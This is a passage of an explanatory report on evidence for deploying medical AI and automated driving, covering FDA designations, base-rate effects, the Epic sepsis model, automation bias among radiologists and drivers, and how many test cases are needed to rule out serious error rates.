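The FDA can give a Breakthrough designation to a product that may treat or diagnose a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating disease more effectively. The designation gives the company more contact with FDA experts and priority in later reviews, but not permission to sell the product. Companies request it before they apply to market the product, and the FDA answers within 60 days, according to the FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program*.

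By 30 June 2026, the FDA had granted 1,320 Breakthrough designations, and 210 of these products (16%) had received marketing authorisation. The rest have not necessarily failed, since many are still in development. Stanford Law School reports that recalls have affected about one in ten authorised Breakthrough devices of all kinds.

Two companies with a designation for report-writing software also have other products that the FDA has authorised, so a buyer could easily confuse them.

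| Product | What it does | FDA status |
|---|---|---|
| DeepHealth Chest XRay | Marks four kinds of abnormality | Cleared, September 2026 |
| Aidoc BriefCase-Triage for CT | Helps put urgent body scans first | Cleared, January 2026 |
| Aidoc First Read | Drafts chest X-ray reports | Designation announced in June 2026 |
| Harrison.ai Annalise Enterprise | Detects abnormalities on scans | Cleared, March 2026 |
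| Harrison.ai draft reporting | Drafts radiology reports | Designation announced in November 2026, not cleared |

Drafting a whole report is a much broader task than marking four kinds of abnormality. A report can leave something out, invent a finding, put a real finding on the wrong side, or describe a finding correctly but draw the wrong conclusion.

Harrison.ai states clearly that its report-writing software is for investigational use only. In *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company says radiologists in a pilot study finished reports 49% faster with the software's drafts. In a separate internal test, the drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. These results on real radiology work are promising, but the company doesn't report how many false findings the drafts contained or how often radiologists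 accepted them, so the results don't show whether the final reports were better.

### Generative AI and the next set of rules

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that none of them uses generative AI, which produces new text or images. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes an apparent exception, a cleared app in which a language model only handles the conversation with patients and a fixed algorithm calculates the doses. For that reason, the FDA may not count the app as a generative device.

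In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how it should review generative devices. Its paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* raises the idea of assessing them somewhat as medical schools and hospitals assess doctors. A device would first take benchmark tests, and clinical tests would then have to confirm that it works as intended. The paper is for discussion only and changes no rules.

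Benchmark scores could thus become part of the evidence for approval, which would make shortcuts in medical benchmarks a problem for the regulator as well as for buyers. The clinical stage could catch a model that had scored well by guessing from the wording of the questions, but only if it included the kinds of patients and images that the device would be used with in practice. According to Medical Device Network, the FDA has already acknowledged that tests on old data and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device behaves in a changing clinic.

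Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. Monitoring can find problems that no earlier test would have revealed, but the first patients would bear more of the risk. The discussion paper keeps an important safeguard by requiring the manufacturer to evaluate the finished device rather than rely on the foundation model's results alone.

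### Why the mix of patients matters

Even an honest test of the right task can give a buyer the wrong impression if the disease is rarer among the buyer's patients than in the test, as the earlier example of a balanced test showed. The general formula uses sensitivity (the share of ill patients whom a test flags), specificity (the share of healthy patients whom it clears) and prevalence (the share of patients who have the disease):

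P(ill | flagged) = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The table extends the earlier example, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, to three groups of 10,000 patients.

| Share of patients who are ill | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Ill patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% | 500 |
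| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% | 100 |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8.3% | 10 |

A company could truthfully advertise the figure in the first row to a screening clinic whose patients resemble those in the last row. The model could still help doctors there decide whose scan to read first, because when only 1% of patients are ill, 99.9% of the patients it clears are healthy.

Researchers often use test sets in which about half the patients are ill, to get enough examples of both groups. AuntMinnie's *LLMs excel at scoliosis detection on spine x-rays* covers a study with 100 X-rays of people with scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine, and 71 normal ones. The study also used 200 MRI scans, half normal and half showing severe narrowing of the spinal canal.

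The test also uses only severe and normal cases, leaving out the mild and borderline ones that are harder to judge. A clinic sees many of these, so the model's sensitivity and specificity could both be lower there than in the test, and the formula can't correct for that.

### The Epic sepsis model

A hospital prediction model has already shown what can happen when a model is widely used before outside testing. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model, which was not a VLM, calculated a risk score from data in the patient's record, such as vital signs and laboratory results.

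Hundreds of US hospitals used a sepsis prediction model before Wong and colleagues published a large independent test of it in 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, and sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. At the alert threshold studied, the model caught only 33% of the sepsis cases. It raised an alert for 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were right.

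Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63. The area under the curve is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

Prevalence explains part of the poor result, but not the low sensitivity. If half the patients in the test had had sepsis, the same 33% sensitivity and 83% specificity would have made about 66% of the alerts right, but the model would still have missed two thirds of the cases.

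Epic disputed the findings and replied that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. If so, a hospital could not have used Epic's original figures to predict how the model would perform there. The study covers one health system and did not measure whether the model harmed patients, but it shows that hundreds of hospitals can adopt a prediction tool before anyone outside the company has published a thorough test.

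The hospitals had performance figures for the right task, but the figures came from the seller and were based on other patients. The deployment did not depend on a puzzle score or a claim about general reasoning. The FDA had not reviewed Epic's model. It has since reviewed at least one product for the same purpose, Bayesian Health's sepsis warning device, which it authorised in April 2026.

### What an automated vehicle needs before it can drive

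The US federal government does not approve new cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes and airbags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards. States decide who may operate a driverless car. In California, a company needs a permit from the motor vehicle department to deploy one, and another from the utilities regulator to carry paying passengers. A driverless taxi company therefore has to pass a review in California, while a driver-assistance system can be sold nationwide without passing it.

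**The European Union** requires advance approval for fully automated vehicles. Under rules from 2022, the manufacturer must document how the system handles foreseeable dangers and show that the company manages safety properly throughout development. The authority can check this with tests on tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer must report safety problems once the vehicles are in use. The EU at first allowed these approvals only for small series. Driver assistance systems also need approval, under different rules.

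**China** also approves car models before sale. Since late 2023, it has had a national pilot programme for cars that can take over the driving under certain conditions. A manufacturer and an operator apply together, and the car must pass tests and a safety assessment before it may drive in areas the authorities have chosen. The first two cars received permits in December 2025. One may drive itself at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and the other at up to 80 km/h in Beijing, both only on specified roads.

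None of these regulatory systems allows a car on the road solely because a VLM scored well at answering questions about pictures. They differ in how much a company must prove in advance and how much the authorities leave to investigations after an accident. A VLM whose abilities are overstated can reach the road most easily in a driver-assistance product in the United States, because the manufacturer certifies its own car and the driver is supposed to catch the errors.

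### The EU AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Their providers must, among other things, manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and make the system appropriately accurate and robust. They must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions. These rules could make it harder to sell a product on an impressive but irrelevant score.

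According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as certain systems for hiring or for emergency calls. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including many medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Medical products still need certification under the existing device law during the delay. The Act's duties mostly don't apply to cars, which it leaves to the vehicle approval rules. They may also not apply to a general chatbot that people decide on their own to use for scans, because the high-risk category depends largely on what the provider intends the system for.

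### The cost of waiting

Waiting for better evidence can also harm people, because US patients already wait longer than they used to for someone to read their scans. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) cites a study that found the time to interpret outpatient scans more than doubled between 2014 and 2023. In emergency departments, waiting for CT results can add up to 150 minutes to a patient's stay. These delays are real, even though the makers of report-writing software like to cite them.

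*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* cites a survey in which people without regular primary care were especially likely to ask chatbots for medical advice. A ban on such answers might leave them with no advice at all. Reason's opinion piece *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI* (2026) argues that lighter rules give consumers access to diagnostics and could help reduce costs. It quotes an estimate that AI could save 5% to 10% of US health spending, but this covers AI throughout health care, so it is weak evidence about AI that reads scans.

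The harm from delaying deployment depends on what care patients would get without the model. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 patients are ill. If nobody reads their scans, all 100 go undetected. The model would find 90 of them but also raise 990 false alarms. Using it could be well worthwhile if a cheap, safe second test can identify the false alarms, but very harmful if the next step is surgery. If a hospital's radiologists already find 95 of the 100 with few false alarms, replacing them with the model would make care worse.

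So the same system can be ready for a clinic without a radiologist but not for a hospital with several. But this calculation depends on sensitivity and specificity measured on similar patients. Without those figures, nobody can know whether the model would find 90 of the 100 or, like Epic's sepsis model, about 33.

In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) argue against waiting for nearly perfect automated cars. In most of the futures they simulated, introducing the cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting. Waymo's reported crash figures, if they are even roughly right, suggest that keeping its taxis off the road would already lead to more injuries. The argument doesn't extend to every car with a VLM, because it applies only to cars that are already safer than human drivers, and XPeng's published figures are too limited to show that its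 cars are.

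## Do human supervisors catch the errors?

DeepHealth's X-ray software works alongside a radiologist's own reading, and the drivers of XPeng's cars have to supervise them. In such cases, a model's mistake does harm only if the person in charge fails to correct it. The overall error rate is

P(final error) = P(model wrong) × P(person does not correct it | model wrong) + P(model right) × P(person overrules it | model right)

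The part after the plus sign covers supervisors who replace a right answer with a wrong one. Experiments with doctors and drivers show that both kinds of failure are common. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it.

### Wrong suggestions on medical images

In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for deciding what to do next. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the radiologists saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. It was right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Sánchez (2026) reports the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly in *Augmentation or erosion?*.

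| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Readers saw a suggestion in both columns, so part of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping them rather than wrong ones misleading them. Sánchez also points out that the AI was simulated, that it made far more errors than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. If only 2% of suggestions were wrong, the same 59.9-point gap would lower the inexperienced readers' average accuracy by 1.2 points, but the radiologist would still be a poor safeguard for the patients in that 2%.

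An AI system can also mislead by failing to mark something. In a 2026 study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of them. The readers caught a median of 71% of these cancers without the AI and 39% with it (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the study provides little evidence of how often this happens in a clinic.

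Experience offered more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which tested nine readers on 20 brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called only 23.3% of the scans unremarkable, compared with 63.3% without the AI. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable with or without the AI. Each percentage is based on just 30 readings.

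Wrong advice from people can mislead doctors too. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received identical wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Trials with language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial from Pakistan. Its 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

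About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. If all the loss came from the three cases with planted errors, it would be about 28 points on those cases. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

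An experiment with images produced a more favourable result. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short text and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice as a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

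Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI. Those who saw a short answer were 5.0 points more accurate, and those who saw a list of diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate, but both of these gains could be due to chance. Radiologists were also much more likely to adopt a wrong diagnosis when it was at the top of a list. They did so in 63% to 80% of cases.

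Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors notice a model's errors. Their figures show this benefit over the list, but not over the short answer. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists adopted its diagnosis 30.4% of the time if they saw the reasoning and 25.0% to 30.6% of the time if they saw the short answer. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by persuading them to accept correct diagnoses, which they did 91% to 94% of the time, compared with 81% to 90% for the short answer. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it wrote out its reasoning.

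GPT-4 by itself still did better than every group of radiologists. With step-by-step reasoning, it diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly, but the radiologists overruled 6% to 9% of those correct diagnoses, or 5 to 7 of every 100 cases. To make up for this, they would have had to correct about a quarter to just over a third of GPT-4's 20 errors per 100 cases, and they corrected fewer than that.

Doctors gained even less from a good model in a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also covers. Fifty physicians worked through complex written cases and scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians made so little use of the model's better answers.

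### Do radiologists correct AI-drafted reports?

The largest study in this section took place during normal hospital work. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, compared 11,980 X-ray reports that radiologists wrote from AI drafts with 11,980 written before the drafts were available. The average time per report fell 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which were AI-assisted and found no difference in clinical accuracy.

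The radiologists edited the drafts, making about 31 word changes per 100 words of draft for a typical chest X-ray and about 63 for other X-rays. Later corrections were about equally common in the assisted reports (17) and the others (16), according to Physics World. However, these corrections only cover errors that someone noticed, and 800 reports are too few to detect a small rise in rare, serious errors. If half of the reports were AI-assisted, a rise in their serious error rate from 1% to 2% would mean about 8 serious errors instead of 4. The study was also not randomised, though a comparison group of radiologists without the drafts showed no change in speed over the same period.

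In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) tested error-catching more directly by planting one to three errors in half of the drafts. Three readers reported on 20 chest CT scans. With drafts, the median reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds, and the final reports contained an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors, compared with 0.38 without drafts. These averages represent about 8 errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29, so the study could not have detected a moderate increase in errors. Four of the researchers, including the senior author, work part-time for a radiology AI company.

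The time saved varies a great deal between studies and between readers:

- Five radiologists needed 19.8 seconds per chest X-ray with AI drafts and 34.2 without, and their reports improved (Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*).
- In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, one radiologist wrote reports 27% faster with a VLM and another took 9% longer. The overall saving of 7.8% could be due to chance.
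- *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) reports that the average time for a CT scan fell from 26.25 to 13.13 minutes when readers had the model's report.
- With a model's full reasoning and a draft, radiologists took about 2.5 minutes for an abnormal chest X-ray instead of 5.5, according to *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025).

The last two studies also asked radiologists whether the AI had biased them towards wrong conclusions. The radiologists' answers are weak evidence, because someone who has accepted a wrong finding usually doesn't know it is wrong.

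### Why errors get past the reader

A radiologist who receives an X-ray with a finished draft report has to decide whether the draft is right rather than work out what the image shows, and the draft influences where the radiologist looks. In the eye-tracking study, readers searched slightly less when the AI had missed a cancer, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also spent 25 seconds on mammograms without AI marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more.

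Omissions are especially hard to catch this way. The software that Acosta and colleagues used highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, so the reader could check a false finding against that part of the scan. A missed tumour had no highlight, so the reader had to search the whole scan to find it, which is the work the draft is meant to shorten.

A draft that comes with an explanation may also seem complete. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that this is why the list of five diagnoses misled their radiologists. They cite research in which people shown a list of possible causes overlooked the ones it omitted, and the effect grew with the length of the list. Checking a fluent argument takes more work than checking a mark on an image, because the reader must rethink the diagnosis. People defer to a machine more as its output gets harder to verify, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping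 and resurgence of humanness*.

Finally, the radiologist learns from experience that the drafts are usually right. If one draft in 100 contains a serious error, 99 out of 100 careful checks will find no serious error. In a study of five radiologists and 756 chest X-rays, the share of AI reports that they approved without changes increased considerably over time, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. They might have had good reason to trust the reports more, or they might have been checking less. None of the medical trials above varied the error rate, so the best evidence that reliable automation makes people less attentive comes from driving.

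### Drivers who supervise a car

Current driver-assistance systems need a lot of supervision. AAA (2025), the American motoring organisation, tested several in heavy traffic, driving each car for about 16 hours. A notable event occurred every 9.1 minutes on average, most often because the system reacted poorly to another car cutting in. The driver had to step in during 85% of these events, or about once every 11 minutes.

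Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) found in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* that drivers became less attentive despite such frequent failures. For four weeks, 29 people in three groups drove cars that could keep their lane and their distance from the car ahead. In the last two weeks, they were more likely to be distracted or to take both hands off the wheel with the system on than when driving manually. Two of the groups had become more distracted since the first two weeks, while the third was often distracted from the start.

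Even attentive drivers react later when they are supervising. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers in a simulator and told them that the automated system could not respond to hazards. When a pedestrian stepped out or a car turned across their path, supervising drivers looked at the hazard about as early as in manual driving, but braked or steered 0.6 to 1 second later. At the simulated speed of 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 13 metres in one second. Drivers often slowed down before the danger was certain when driving manually, but tended to wait when supervising.

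The delay can be longer when the system fails without a warning. Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025) found that drivers with their hands on the wheel began to steer after 3.7 seconds on average, and drivers with their hands off after 8.5 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 100 metres in the shorter time and 240 metres in the longer. Every driver in the hands-on group acted before the car drifted out of its lane.

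More advanced systems let drivers do other things and ask them to take over when necessary. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, report an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases. Averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than average, so a system designed for the average driver would give slower drivers too little time. Much longer warnings are not always better, because drivers may mistake them for false alarms.

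*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports road tests in which two current cars asked the driver to take over only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before they left their lane. A driver who relied on these warnings would usually react too late.

*Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a study in which people using automated driving overestimated their awareness of the situation and recognised hazards more slowly than active drivers.

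### What improves checking

**An independent first reading** should stop the AI's draft from steering the radiologist's search. The readers in *NV-Reason-CT* said they had examined each scan carefully themselves and had missed nothing that the AI found. If so, the AI made them faster but not more accurate. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions clearly improved accuracy when they came early, but hardly helped once doctors had formed their own hypotheses. A first reading may therefore protect doctors from bad advice but also make them less open to good advice. A trial could measure both effects by randomising when the AI's answer appears.

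Dratsch and colleagues suggest displaying the model's uncertainty as one safeguard, though their experiment did not test it. This could direct attention to the cases most likely to be wrong, but only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and many medical VLMs are confident when they are wrong.

Explanations have mixed results. They improved accuracy in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, but in an older study they did not reliably protect clinicians from a deliberately biased AI. Clinicians shown its predictions were 61.7% accurate without explanations and 63.9% accurate with them, a difference that could be due to chance (AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*). In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. Biased suggestions removed much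 of the benefit, and further reasoning by the model did not restore it.

Even after training, the physicians in Pakistan were still susceptible to planted errors. They might have done worse without the course, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. For drivers, Hussain and colleagues' results favour requiring hands on the wheel. Reagan and colleagues recommend that cars monitor whether drivers are watching the road, though their trial did not test such monitoring.

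**Giving the AI a narrow task whose results are easy to check** has the strongest evidence. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, radiologists supported by AI found 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual double reading. They raised no more false alarms and had 44% less reading to do. Sánchez suggests that AI helps in such tasks because a radiologist can quickly inspect the spot it marks. The trial did not test the AI alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists added.

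Some evidence suggests that people and a VLM can do better together than either does alone. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied junior radiologists who edited a small VLM's draft reports for 296 patients. Most of the expert judges preferred the edited report to one from an unaided junior radiologist in 54.3% of cases, but preferred the AI's own report in only 30.4%. Editing the drafts also took 18.3% less time than writing reports from scratch. A senior radiologist then reviewed every report before doctors used it.

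Relying on AI may weaken the skills that supervisors need. In a trial with 685 patients, software that marks suspicious growths during a colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. But within months of four Polish centres introducing such software, the share fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in examinations done without it. Sánchez treats this as an early signal, because other changes over the same period could explain the drop. If the effect is real, doctors may be worse at catching an AI system's errors after months of routine use than they were before the hospital adopted it.

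## What tests would show that a system is ready?

Doctors and drivers miss many of the errors they are supposed to catch, so a buyer needs to know both how often a system errs and how well it works with the people who use it. No single test can establish both, but a sequence of tests can come close. The cheap tests should come first, so that a weak system fails before anyone spends years on a trial.

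| Test | What a good result makes unlikely | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Private or newly written items | The model remembered the answers | The wording gives the answers away |
| Text-only baseline | The wording gives the answers away | The model uses the wrong part of the image |
| Altered and swapped images | The model ignores or misuses the image | The result was one lucky run |
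| Repeated runs | The result was one lucky run | The system works only where its developer tested it |
| Other sites, scanners or roads | The system works only where its developer tested it | Users follow its mistakes or ignore its good advice |
| Trial in the real workflow | Users and system do badly together | Patients, equipment or software change later |
| Monitoring after release | A later change goes unnoticed | People come to harm before anyone reacts |

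### Stating the ability and the use

Before testing a system, testers have to define what it should be able to do. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined the ability they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 53% of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers rating the same article often disagreed.

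Bean and colleagues recommend that developers define the ability being tested, exclude other demands from the test, choose representative items, disclose reused material, check whether items have leaked into training data, use statistics, study the errors, and justify the test's relevance.

Bean and colleagues apply these to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Its creators defined the task clearly and gave their model a calculator so that arithmetic mistakes would not hide its reasoning. But models do markedly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because the originals leaked into training data. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths, but see a problem with treating its score as a measure of logical reasoning. Inferring general visual reasoning from a puzzle score has a similar problem.

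A usable description of a model's task in a hospital might be: "On chest X-rays of adults in our emergency department, the model flags collapsed lungs so that a radiologist reads those scans first." This specifies the patients, the images and the decision, and it makes clear that the worst error is leaving a scan of a collapsed lung waiting in the queue. The claim that a model "understands X-rays" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify any result that a tester could count.

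A test's result can depend heavily on what counts as an error. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography AI on past scans of 115,973 women from Britain's National Health Service. The AI caught 91% of the cancers that doctors had found at that screening. When the researchers also counted cancers found over the following 39 months, it caught 54%. The first figure leaves out the cancers that doctors missed at the screening. On the stricter count, the AI still did better than the first human reader, who caught 44%.

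A developer can also check whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests by comparing its ranking of models with those of other benchmarks. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, collected the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks often resembled rankings on knowledge benchmarks as closely as they resembled rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. The way benchmarks scored answers was about twice as strong a predictor of which rankings would agree as the ability they were supposed to measure.

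One of these benchmarks, BBQ, tests for social bias. An item says that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons poorly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to those on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks.

These correlations need careful interpretation because stronger models tend to do better on every test, and Desai and colleagues did not correct for that. The method would still be useful in medicine. If a new X-ray test ranks models the way a written medical exam does, but differently from other X-ray tests, it may mostly measure medical knowledge. Desai and colleagues have published their data so that others can run such checks at relatively low cost.

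### New items and changed images

Private test questions stop developers from tuning a model to the test, and newly written questions cannot have been in the model's training data. *Beyond Classification Accuracy* introduces Neural-MedBench, a small new test that combines brain scans with patient records and clinical notes. GPT-4o, Claude 4 and MedGemma did much worse on it than on conventional medical datasets. But Neural-MedBench is also deliberately harder, so the drop does not prove that the models had memorised the older questions. To show that, a tester would have to write new questions of the same kind as the old ones and check with doctors that they were equally hard.

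New questions can have the same bias as old ones. Bean and colleagues give the example of a maths exam that forbids calculators. Its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so scores on the exam cannot be used to predict how a model would cope with large numbers. In medicine, a random sample of a hospital's recent scans largely avoids this bias, because no question writer has selected them. The sample still needs reliable answers, from laboratory results or following up with the patients.

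Private test items also become less reliable with repeated use. Each time a developer sees the scores and keeps the best-scoring version, the model becomes a little better suited to that particular test. Testers should therefore hold some items back for the final decision.

The next step is to test the system without the images. To compare models, evaluators can then use a procedure such as B-Clean to discard the questions that a model answered without them. If a diagnostic system also receives the patient's history, the text-only score measures how well it does with the history alone, so the hospital can see what the image adds.

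A tester should then reverse the order of the slices, which should leave a diagnosis unchanged, and swap in another patient's scan, which should often change it. Both tests are necessary because a model that ignored the images would pass the first. The tester should also give the model a fair chance to decline to answer. In the stress tests at Microsoft, Gu and colleagues told the models to reply only with one of the answer options, which may have made some of them less likely to report that the image was missing.

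### Repeated runs

Many models can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Suppose model A always gets the same 90 of 100 scans right and the other 10 wrong, while model B has a 90% chance of being right on each scan. You couldn't tell them apart from a single run, but you could from five. You could also see whether taking the majority answer of the five runs would help. It would raise model B's accuracy to about 99% but leave model A's at 90%.

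A tester should report the typical result as well as the best. Bean and colleagues cite an evaluation in which repeated trials showed that the models could do the tasks but usually didn't, and that the highest scores came from answers they were unlikely to give. The best result is important to a researcher who wants to know what a model might be capable of, but a patient is more likely to get a typical one.

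### Other hospitals, scanners and roads

Kelly and colleagues' study shows why good results on past scans are not enough. After testing the AI on past scans, they ran it at 12 London screening sites, where it read 9,266 new mammograms without its results affecting anyone's care.

At the two services that ran these sites, the AI would at first have called back 11.3% and 12.3% of the women for more tests, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After about two weeks, the team made the AI's threshold stricter, and its rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%.

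The AI could still tell cancer from healthy tissue equally well, with an area under the curve of 0.98 on both the old and the new scans. The threshold was wrong because the team had set it using scans from around 2016, and the new scans were from 2023. There had been a warning sign in the old data, where the AI called back 10.9% of women scanned on one manufacturer's newer model, compared with 6.3% on its older model.

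A silent test of this kind is cheap compared with a trial and puts no patient at risk. It can't show how doctors would respond to the AI, because they don't see its answers.

The equivalent test for cars is driving in a new city. Waymo reports that in Atlanta its cars had 86% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same 5.4 million miles. The difference is statistically significant, but 5.4 million miles is too few to compare rates of the worst crashes. A typical driver would have been in only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance, so a system as dangerous as a human driver would have a 30% chance of having none.

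Even results from several cities are weak evidence of how a system would perform on other kinds of road. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's data come only from urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

### How many cases are enough?

A test without a single serious error does not prove that serious errors never happen. The number of error-free cases a tester needs is

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

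where C is the desired confidence and R is the chance of getting through one case without a serious error. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, C is 0.95 and R is 0.99, so n is 299. If the true rate were 1%, a system would get through 299 independent cases without an error only 5% of the time.

The table shows how quickly the numbers grow.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
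|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

A serious error rate just under 1% may be far too high. At that rate, a hospital that reads 100,000 scans a year could have almost 1,000 serious errors.

If the serious error is missing a disease, only patients who have the disease count towards the 299. When 1% of patients have it, a tester needs scans from about 30,000 unselected patients to find that many. Researchers can avoid this by adding patients with the disease, but they then need a separate, representative sample to measure how many alarms are false. The cases must also be independent, so testing 60 patients five times each does not provide 300 cases, nor does using 300 slices from 15 brain scans.

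Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. An automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If there were one death, the fleet would need to drive about 435 million miles by the same method.

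Measuring the death rate itself is even harder. To estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, so less than 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet's injury rate is no higher than the reported rate for human drivers.

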